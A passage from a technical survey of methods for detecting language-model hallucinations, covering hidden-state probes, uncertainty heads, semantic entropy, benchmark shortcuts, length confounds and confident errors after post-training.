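Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use. They also tried making the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also lost about half of the correct answers. Sending the flagged text to a checker instead would avoid that loss. The probe may also have no single entity to flag when an answer links real people, places and dates in a false way.

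*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used two probes on Gemma-3-12B, one to find each checkable claim and another to score how likely it was to be hallucinated. When the score was high, the model had to keep, retract or correct the claim. After further training, and with the best of 32 attempts chosen each time, the system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Of those 58 percentage points, 13 came from the corrections themselves, 35 from leaving the corrections in the text, where they influenced what the model wrote next, and 10 from the model making fewer errors to begin with.

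### Moving a probe to other tasks and models

The medical and mathematical results are the best evidence that Obeso and colleagues' probes learned something general, since the training data included no questions from either test set. The mathematics test is more demanding because the solutions contain no entities to label. The researchers took the highest token score in each solution and compared it with whether the solution was correct.

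Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, scoring within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes on trivia questions. But on long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers, no matter how many training examples they had. This is unfortunate, because short answers take much less work to label.

A probe can also check text from another model if its own model reads that text. Its AUROC on such text was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Probes on larger models did better, and errors by smaller models were easier to find. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own. Obeso and colleagues released their labelled answers, and *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trains its probes on them.

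### Uncertainty heads

Besides hidden states, a detector can use attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model produces a new one. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, trained small networks called uncertainty heads on these weights. For each token, an uncertainty head takes as input the weights on the few tokens just before it and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. It combines this information across the answer and estimates the probability that each claim is false. It has about 10 million parameters and adds about 5% to the time needed to generate and score an answer.

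The researchers trained their detector heads on biographies, which GPT-4o split into claims and labelled. They tested a head for Mistral 7B on seven other subjects. The results below use the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average of the precision measured each time a checker working down the ranking finds an error. Ranking the claims at random gives a score equal to the share of claims that are false.

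| Subject | Random order | Claim-conditioned probability | Hidden-state classifier | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (used in training) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
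| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The head outperformed claim-conditioned probability on every subject. A head for Gemma 2 9B, also trained only on English biographies, outperformed it on biographies in Russian, Chinese and German. These tests are fairly undemanding, though, because all the prompts concern famous people or things and GPT-4o labelled the English answers on every subject.

Adding hidden states to the inputs lowered the head's score on held-out biographies from 0.64 to 0.59. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit, or memorize their training examples, after one to three passes through the data, while heads that used attention might not do so even after ten. In *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), an article from his university, MBZUAI, Shelmanov explains that a detector based on hidden states tends to memorize which topics the model handles well.

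### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a detector without labelling answers as true or false. For each training question, they stored the hidden state from the model's most likely answer, then sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They trained a linear probe to predict from the hidden state whether the entropy was high or low. The trained probe needs only one answer. It can also score a question before the model starts to answer, with slightly lower accuracy.

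The probe seems to track the model's uncertainty. When the researchers added a helpful passage to each TriviaQA question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, even though its training data included no such passages.

On familiar question collections, probes trained to predict semantic entropy found wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On unfamiliar ones, their AUROC averaged 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on outside facts. Sampling ten answers still worked better than using these probes. A probe that imitates semantic entropy should also miss the errors that semantic entropy misses, such as a wrong answer that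 the model gives every time.

### Uncertainty or signs of error

A semantic entropy probe learns to predict uncertainty, while a probe trained on true and false claims learns any pattern that separates them. That pattern may be the model's uncertainty, an obscure topic, or a type of question the model often gets wrong.

Using the model's internal activity can help a detector catch errors that output-based scores miss. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a very small model produces the same wrong answer to a mathematics question in every sample. Semantic entropy is therefore low, but the hidden state still resembles those of uncertain answers.

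Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured the limits of this advantage in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They gave two small open models 12,293 factual sentences to complete and divided the errors into two groups. In one group, the model has learned little about the subject and makes up an answer, such as a birthplace for the obscure Brenda Johnston. In the other, it relies on a strong but misleading association, as when it gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. The researchers separated the groups by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its predictions changed.

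| Detector, on LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC, little knowledge | AUROC, misleading association |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The probe detects some of the confident errors that token probability misses, but 0.69 is weak. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, which can be a correct fact or a misleading association. Errors from misleading associations were most common for well-known subjects, where a reader may be least inclined to check. The results in *HACK* (2025) are more encouraging for errors that models make despite knowing the answer. Probes trained on such errors under one style of prompt also detected them under others.

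Other studies tested how much hidden states add to information that is easier to obtain. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), combining them with output-based scores raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. The gain was at most 0.004 on a task where the output-based scores were already nearly perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions from the prompt alone, including the difficulty of its category. The probe improved accuracy by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

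*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions of which questions it would answer correctly, once the baseline included question difficulty. They could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. That would help a system choose among several attempts, but a checker deciding which of many questions to review may do nearly as well by starting with the hard ones.

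### Tests on new data

Some high scores for probes come from flawed benchmarks. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put both the right and the wrong answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a score based only on the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers' own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a score of at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions, which is therefore poor evidence that probes detect hallucinations.

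Probes did well on HaluBench, where the answers are not in the prompt. Two probes trained on labelled answers averaged 0.88 across twelve models, compared with 0.56 for a method that looks for contradictions among ten samples. A detector using wording alone scored 0.77 even here, so the probes may also rely partly on wording. On RAGTruth, where answers are based on supplied documents, both probes were no better than chance. Probes also transferred badly between datasets. In one test, a probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 there, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth.

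Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a different shortcut in RAGTruth. The collection includes summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions written from structured data. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the descriptions and about half of the other responses. A rule that flagged every description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.75 of the best published detector they compared it with. A linear probe they trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.80 on that collection but 0.51 on another.

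In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025), a score based on the model's confidence predicted hallucinations better than hidden-state probes did on subjects outside the training data, even though hidden states contain far more information. That extra information gives a probe more ways to learn patterns that hold only in its training data.

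*Grounding Probes* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion with RAGTruth. Its probes read the hidden states of a separate "observer" model, not the model that wrote the text, so they can check text from closed models. But RAGTruth's training and test labels follow the same annotation rules, so the probes may partly have learned those rules. Each probe is also trained on one observer model's hidden states, and the researchers expect that it would not work on another's.

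The amount of training data may explain some of the disagreement. Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 answers from five models, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu had only about 400 training examples for most collections. But more variety does not always help much. When Shelmanov and colleagues added six more subjects to the training data, results on the remaining subject improved by at most 0.02. Anyone using a probe on a new subject should therefore test it on labelled answers from that subject. Labelling can be inexpensive if a language model does it reliably. Shelmanov and colleagues spent around $100 on GPT-4o's labels for about 3,300 biographies.

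## How closely 46 uncertainty scores track hallucination

Most studies described so far tested a few scores on one or two kinds of task. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scores on four tasks, each with its own definition of hallucination. They used three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, which gives twelve combinations of task and model.

| Task | What the model has to do | What counts as an error | Share of answers with errors |
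|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Summarize a document, answer from a passage, or describe structured data | Any text that contradicts the supplied material or has no support in it | 57–67% |
| PreciseWikiQA | Answer a short factual question from memory | A wrong answer (refusals do not count) | 86–93% |
| LongWiki | Write a long factual answer from memory | Too few supported claims, or too many unsupported ones | 74–89% |
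| NonExistentRefusal | Respond to a question about something invented | Failing to reject the question | 83–96% |

Human annotators labelled the RAGTruth answers. Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers for the other three tasks, which come from HalluLens, the benchmark with the invented bookstore. With a Qwen model as the judge instead, the 46 scores stayed in nearly the same order, even though the two judges agreed on only 72% of Mistral's long answers.

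The LongWiki label measures more than hallucination. It combines precision, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, with a quota of 32 supported claims:

recall = supported claims / 32, up to a maximum of 1

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer counts as an error if its F1 is below 0.5, so an answer with no false claims can still be an error if it makes too few claims. For example, an answer with ten supported claims and no false ones has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.31 and an F1 of 0.48. Llama 2 13B averaged only 19 claims per answer, and nearly all its answers reached the length limit. Its error rate was 86% by F1 and 63% by precision alone.

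### The prediction–rejection ratio

Besides AUROC, Agnimo and colleagues report the prediction–rejection ratio. It measures how much the remaining answers improve as someone removes the most uncertain ones. The calculation records the average quality of the remaining answers at every possible cut-off, then averages those figures. It does the same for random removal and for perfect removal, which takes out the worst answers first:

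ratio = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

Each A is one of these averages. A ratio of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse than random.

In the earlier example with ten claims, the false ones were at ranks 1, 3 and 6. Before any removals, 70% of the claims are true. With claims removed in rank order, 78% of those remaining are true after one removal, 75% after two, and 100% from the sixth onwards. This share averages 87.2% over zero to nine removals, compared with 70.0% for random removal and 93.5% for perfect removal. The ratio is the score's gain over random removal divided by the gain from perfect removal, which is 17.2/23.5, or 0.73.

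Like AUROC, this ratio can fail to show when the top-ranked claims include few errors. Moving the false claims to ranks 1, 4 and 5 raises the ratio slightly to 0.75, even though the top three claims then include one error instead of two.

### Results by task

The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three models. Eccentricity measures how widely ten sampled answers spread out, based here on how strongly they contradict each other.

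| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Average log probability per token | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Eccentricity | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
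| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The scores were most useful for short factual answers, where the best averaged 0.75. The highest prediction–rejection ratio on these answers was 0.45, a little under half of the possible improvement. On long answers, no score averaged more than 0.65.

On RAGTruth, which tests faithfulness to a supplied document, many scores were near or below chance. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.32 on Mistral's answers, so the hallucinated answers usually looked more certain than the faithful ones.

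One likely reason is that hallucinations take up little of each answer. In more than half of the RAGTruth answers with a hallucination, the text marked as hallucinated made up less than a tenth of the tokens, so a score for the whole answer mostly reflects text without hallucinations. The best AUROC was also higher for text that contradicted the document than for text that added something unsupported. For Llama 2 13B, it was 0.75 for contradictions and 0.67 for unsupported additions, and the other two models had similar or smaller gaps in the same direction.

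A reference text helps much more on short answers than on RAGTruth. AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, reached 0.90 on PreciseWikiQA when it could compare the response with the correct answer. On RAGTruth it reached 0.71, barely above the best uncertainty scores.

How well a score ranked on one task barely predicted how well it ranked on another. Agnimo and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of score pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the same model on different tasks, tau averaged 0.09 to 0.13, so the rankings agreed on about 55% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Choosing a score for summaries based on its results on short questions would therefore be only slightly better than choosing at random.

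Changing the model while keeping the task mattered less. Tau was 0.71 on LongWiki and 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, but 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal. On RAGTruth, for example, the plain probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama 2 7B.

### Plain probability as a baseline

The plain probability of the answer takes almost no extra computation, yet it averaged 0.64 over the four tasks. Semantic entropy, which needs ten more answers, averaged 0.55. Claim-conditioned probability averaged 0.67, but it requires an entailment model and ranked answers in much the same order as plain probability. The test used a simplified version of this method that compared alternative words by themselves instead of inside the claim and gave one score to the whole answer.

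Averaging the log probabilities over the tokens, the usual correction for length, lowered the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.44 on RAGTruth and from 0.67 to 0.43 on NonExistentRefusal. It made almost no difference on LongWiki, where answers tended to reach the same length limit. Plain probability therefore probably predicts hallucination partly because it depends on the answer's length.

### Attention scores and density estimators

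The attention score uses the weight that each token gives to itself in the model's middle layer. It adds up the negative logarithms of these weights over the whole text and averages the total over the layer's attention heads, which are separate sets of weights:

attention score = −(1/H) × Σ ln(weight of a token on itself)

H is the number of heads, and the sum covers every head and every token. No weight can exceed 1, so each token adds zero or more to the score, and longer texts tend to score higher. The prompt's tokens count too, so a long source document also raises the score. This may explain why the attention score performs so much like token count in the table. The two had a rank correlation of 0.61.

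Density estimators measure how unusual an answer looks inside the model. The basic one, Mahalanobis distance, averages the hidden states over an answer's tokens and measures how far the result lies from the centre of a set of training answers:

distance = √[(e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)]

Here e is the answer's average hidden state, μ is the average of e over the training answers, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the training answers vary around μ. If e were a single number, the distance would be the number of standard deviations between e and μ.

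This score and a variant that subtracts the distance from ordinary web text were among the five worst in ten of the twelve combinations. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated answers may not look unusual, because the model produces them in the same way as correct ones. Reversing the ranking would turn the AUROC of 0.27 on RAGTruth into a respectable 0.73, but it is hard to know in advance whether to reverse it. On NonExistentRefusal, reversing would help for Llama 2 7B, where the AUROC was 0.18, but hurt for Llama 2 13B, where it was 0.60.

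### Length as a confounder

For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, the number of tokens in the answer was the best score, with an AUROC of 0.75. The model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth. On NonExistentRefusal, token count had an AUROC of 0.87 for the same model, probably because rejecting a question takes fewer words than describing something invented.

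A longer answer has more chances to contain an error. Suppose every claim has a 10% chance of being false, whatever the length of the answer. An answer with 3 claims then has a 27% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.9³), and an answer with 18 claims has an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Ranking answers by length would therefore seem to predict hallucination, even though claims in long answers are no less reliable. It wouldn't save a checker any time, because an answer with six times as many claims takes about six times as long to check.

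Length may also stand in for the type of task, the shortcut that Dubanowska and colleagues found in RAGTruth.

To separate length from uncertainty, Agnimo and colleagues divided each model's RAGTruth answers into five groups by length. Within these groups, token count's average AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. Plain probability and claim-conditioned probability still had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75 in every group of Mistral's answers, so for that model they detected more than length. For both Llama models, the two scores' AUROCs fell to about chance or below.

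### Labels that favour some scores

The effect of length on RAGTruth is real in that people found more hallucinations in longer answers. But in many earlier studies, the labels themselves depended on length. These studies used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, to compare each answer with a short reference answer, and marked the answer wrong if the overlap was too low.

Suppose the reference answer is "Paris". The answer "It is Paris" has three words, one of which matches, so its ROUGE score is 0.50. "The capital city of France is Paris" has one match in seven words and scores 0.25. With a common cut-off of 0.3, the first answer counts as right and the second as wrong. Any uncertainty score that rises with length will then seem to predict an error.

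Random mistakes in the labels do less harm to a comparison. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels that are flipped at random with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

This is exact when half of the answers are wrong. If p is 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74 and one of 0.70 appears as 0.66. Both move towards 0.5 but stay in the same order. Mistakes that depend on length can change the order, because they raise the measured AUROC of some scores and lower that of others.

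*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight scores with seven ways of labelling answers and found that the ranking of the scores changed with the labelling method. Token and character counts were competitive with the real uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. In a check of 450 answers, each labelled by four people, the judge models agreed most closely with the human labels.

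*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much ROUGE had inflated the results for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The largest drop was for Mistral on real search questions, where the AUROC of the average log probability fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides the difference by the lower number. Measured from the starting value, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy's average AUROC fell less, from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral, and hardly changed for Llama.

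The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no new facts. After four repetitions, the AUROC on the search questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964 under ROUGE labels.

The two studies differ on how useful length is once the labels improve. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of ten sampled answers still did nearly as well as semantic entropy with a judge model (0.713 against 0.732 for Mistral, and 0.721 against 0.773 for Llama). Those models often gave long answers despite instructions to be brief, and their wrong answers tended to be longer. Length might be a weaker predictor for models that keep their answers short.

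Kuhn and colleagues' first tests of semantic entropy, described earlier, used ROUGE to label answers as correct or incorrect. Their AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA is therefore less reliable than the later *Nature* results, for which GPT-4 marked the answers.

Researchers can also make a score look better by choosing favourable labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues recorded how often each score ranked in the top three across their tests, first with labels from several judge models and then with whichever labels suited that score best. Switching to the most favourable labels raised the top-three rate from 38% to 69% for the probability of the model's most likely answer, and from 13% to 50% for the lowest token probability in an answer.

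The paper recommends calculating the AUROC separately with each of several judges and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach about 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved that. Many published differences between scores are smaller than 0.04.

### Moving a cut-off to new questions

A system that must judge each answer as it arrives needs a cut-off score, usually set using labelled examples. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such cut-offs still work on new questions, using 19 uncertainty scores with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini.

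They set each cut-off to catch a chosen share of the errors in 500 labelled examples, then measured the share it caught among 1,000 new answers. The average recall error is the average gap between the two, over all targets from 0 to 100%:

average recall error = average of |target share − share caught|

The table shows this error for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA questions, with cut-offs from three sources.

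| Score | Cut-off from TriviaQA | Cut-off from search questions | Cut-off from school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Average log probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Attention score | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

When the cut-off was set using examples from the same collection, most scores missed the target by less than 5 percentage points on average. When it was set on mathematics questions, P(True) and the attention score missed by about 26 points. A system meant to catch 70% of errors might then catch fewer than half, or flag far more answers than intended. Stated confidence missed by 17 points even with a cut-off from the same collection, probably because so many answers have the same stated confidence.

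Semantic entropy and eccentricity were among the few scores whose error stayed below 0.10 for both models and all three sources. This makes them safer choices when the labelled examples may not match the questions in use. However, both did poorly on RAGTruth, so a stable cut-off on quiz questions does not guarantee a useful ranking on other data.

### Changes to the prompt

Bakman and colleagues also tested whether the scores still worked when the prompt changed. Adding three earlier questions and answers, as in an ongoing chat, made little difference to any score except the attention score. One or two typos in the question also did little harm.

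Instructions to sound confident were more damaging. For Llama, the researchers added a passage that included "Avoid hesitation or uncertainty", and for GPT-4o mini they found a similar prompt by automated search. Many scores got worse, especially those based on token probabilities with GPT-4o mini. Scores that compare sampled answers were less affected. A company could easily add such an instruction to its chatbot's system prompt to improve the tone, so it makes sense to test the score with the exact prompt in use.

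Combining scores can help when no single one is reliable. Bakman and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to put all 19 scores on a common scale, then averaged them. For GPT-4o mini on TriviaQA, this raised the prediction–rejection ratio from 0.77 for the best single score to 0.83. But on mathematics, the simple average did slightly worse than the best single score for both models. A weighted combination fitted to the same examples did slightly better, but computing 19 scores for every answer would usually take too much computation for such a small gain.

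### What the older models leave unsettled

Agnimo and colleagues used old models because RAGTruth's human labels apply only to answers collected from models of that period. The answers came without token probabilities, so the researchers ran each answer back through the model that generated it to get them. Using the same three models for every task made the tasks comparable, but all three have at most 13 billion parameters and are far weaker than current models.

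They were also wrong on at least 86% of the short questions they tried to answer, so ranking their answers by uncertainty could save little checking. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, which changes both the share of checked answers that turn out to be wrong and the kinds of errors that remain.

Tests on newer models support the result for short answers. Semantic entropy reached 0.835 in Chejarla's tests, and Bakman and colleagues found prediction–rejection ratios of up to 0.78 on TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B. These tests used different questions and labels from PreciseWikiQA, so we can't conclude from the higher figures that newer models' uncertainty is more informative.

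It is much less clear whether the weak results on supplied documents still hold. A current model may add fewer unsupported claims when it summarizes a document, and its remaining errors may be easier or harder to detect. The three models also answered directly, without the long reasoning that many current models write first. Before using uncertainty to choose which summaries to check, a team should label errors in a sample of its own model's summaries and test whether the score predicts them better than token count does among summaries of similar length.

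## Wrong answers that the model gives with high certainty

An uncertainty score can find a model's errors only if the model shows signs of doubt when it makes them. We have good theoretical reason to expect doubt when a model lacks a fact, but that reasoning doesn't cover a falsehood the model has learned, a mistake it repeats in every sample, or a question that rests on a false assumption. Experiments since 2025 also show that models can be confidently wrong about things they know.

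### Why missing facts should cause doubt

Training a chatbot has two main stages. Pretraining fits a base model to a large collection of text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable even if every sentence in the training text is true.

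"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with a prompt that requested an answer only if the model knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. A model that never learned the date can't work it out from his name.

The proof compares writing an answer with an easier job, telling valid statements from false ones. A base model can do the easier job by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. On a test made up half of valid statements and half of randomly chosen errors, the two jobs are related as follows:

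error rate ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − valid statements / possible errors − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, which should be small after pretraining. Suppose a model can only guess at a fifth of the birthdays. It correctly classifies statements about the others as true or false but gets half of the statements about that fifth wrong, so it misclassifies 10% overall. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the model's error rate when it generates birthdays must be at least 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − δ, or just under 20% if δ is close to zero. The factor of 2 appears because a guess between true and false is right half the time, while a guess at a date is almost always wrong.

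The ecological formula that McCabe and colleagues applied to sampled answers can also estimate the share of facts missing from the training text, using the facts that appear there only once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) restates their result as showing that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the probability of meeting a fact missing from its training text.

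A well-fitted model should also be unsure about these facts. With no information about a birthday, it should give each date a probability of about 1/365. Ten samples would then usually produce ten different dates and a semantic entropy of 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Uncertainty scores should therefore work best on rare facts. But this argument is about base models, and people mostly use post-trained models.

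### Errors that cause little doubt

Kalai and colleagues also describe errors that come from a model being bad at a task. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The correct answer is 1. Even if the trials were split evenly between 2 and 3, the semantic entropy would be only 0.69, less than for the bridge question, where most of the samples agreed.

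A model can be even more certain of falsehoods it learned from its training text. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that hallucinations generally had higher entropy than correct answers, but that common misconceptions, such as popular misquotations, had low entropy. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that comparison with outside evidence detects such errors most directly, because the model can state them confidently and consistently. In its tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 across five benchmarks.

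Faulty reasoning can also recur in every sample. HLTH (2026), a health-technology events company, describes a case in which a patient has a dry cough and takes enalapril, a blood-pressure drug that often causes dry coughs. The cough began before the first dose, so the drug could not have started it. Models still attributed the cough to the drug, and some advised stopping it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so after correctly working out the order of events. Medical text links the drug to the cough so often that sampling again may well produce the same mistake.

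Errors of this kind may be common in medicine. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, attribute 64–72% of residual hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning, so the argument about missing facts explains only a minority of those errors. The models may not have been certain in all the cases of failed reasoning, since a model can also reason differently each time and reach different wrong answers.

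False premises can also lead a model to give wrong answers with high certainty. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they often say "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. A model that accepts the premise could answer "two" in every sample, so its entropy would be 0. In Agnimo and colleagues' tests on questions about invented things, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58.

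### Confident errors about things the model knows

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that missing knowledge and learned falsehoods can't explain. They used quiz questions from TriviaQA and real search questions, and worked in four steps:

1. Have the model answer each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. Keep the questions it consistently answers correctly.
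2. Ask those questions again after a short passage that sets a scene. In one version, a child begins "I'm working on a big school project" and asks for help. In the other, two students named Alice and Bob prepare for a test, and the text contains spelling mistakes.
3. Collect the wrong answers, and remove any that look like synonyms or variants of the right one. This step removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors.
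4. Measure the model's certainty in the remaining errors.

The first certainty measure was the probability of the answer's first token. The second was the gap between that probability and the next highest, and the third was semantic entropy over ten samples. For each measure, the researchers chose the cut-off *t* that gave the smallest total of two kinds of mistake:

(wrong answers with certainty above *t*) + (right answers with certainty below *t*)

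This calculation used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Using the natural proportions, which include far more right answers, would have lowered the cut-off and counted more errors as certain.

The main tests covered base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Changing the prompt led the models to give wrong answers on 2–20% of the questions they had shown they could answer, and 10–40% of those errors had certainty above the cut-off. For the base Mistral model with the child's prompt, 691 of about 19,600 quiz answers were wrong, and about 20% of these errors had a first-token probability above 0.5. These roughly 140 confident errors made up only 0.7% of all the answers.

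Some of them may not be errors at all. The table shows four of the six examples in the paper.

| Question | Original answer | Answer after the child's prompt | First-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the publisher of the third *Harry Potter* book? | Scholastic | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 |
| What gas does concentrated hydrochloric acid give off? | Hydrogen chloride | Hydrogen gas | 0.98 |
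| Who played the mother in *Lost in Space*? | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 |
| What measures the number of different species in an area? | Biodiversity | Species richness | 0.31 |

The first two new answers are wrong. But Molly Parker played the mother in the 2018 series, as June Lockhart had in the 1960s, and "species richness" is the standard term for the number of species in an area. The paper counts both answers as hallucinations because its reference list contains only the other answer to each question. So the 10% to 40% range probably includes some correct answers.

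The Alice and Bob prompt has a different weakness, because it gives a model playing Bob some reason to answer like a mediocre student. In the prompt, most students get at most three of the four questions right, and Bob only needs to pass. The child's prompt contains no such hint and still produced confident errors.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the confident errors were random noise by comparing which questions produced them under the two prompts. They measured overlap as the number of questions with confident errors under both prompts divided by the number with confident errors under either. For the instruction-trained Mistral model on quiz questions, the overlap was 36%, compared with 14% for its least certain errors and 8% for equally large random sets of its errors. This shows that the model tends to be confidently wrong on particular questions, although correct answers marked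 as wrong would also recur under both prompts.

The researchers then tested methods that make a model decline to answer when it is uncertain. These methods missed a notable share of the errors for all six models, and the one that counted distinct sampled answers missed the most. Stricter cut-offs would have caught more errors but also blocked more correct answers. In the published version, Simhi and colleagues report that mitigation methods worked worse on the confident errors than on hallucinations in general. For methods that rely on uncertainty, this is partly because the study selected errors the model made with high certainty, which a filter for low certainty can't catch.

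*HACK*, a follow-up, provides better evidence that the models had the knowledge. It used steering, which changes a model's hidden states to push it towards correct answers. Steering corrected up to 22% of the errors on questions the model could answer, but less than 8% on questions it couldn't. It also found confident errors of this kind at rates of 9% to 43%. A probe trained specifically on these errors did 1% to 5% better than general methods.

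### What post-training does to certainty

In the 2025 study, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested this difference on a larger scale. They asked five pairs of base and post-trained models 22,267 factual questions, and counted an answer as confident if its average token probability was at least 0.95. (They used the geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging the log probabilities.)

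| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers wrong, base | Share of confident answers wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
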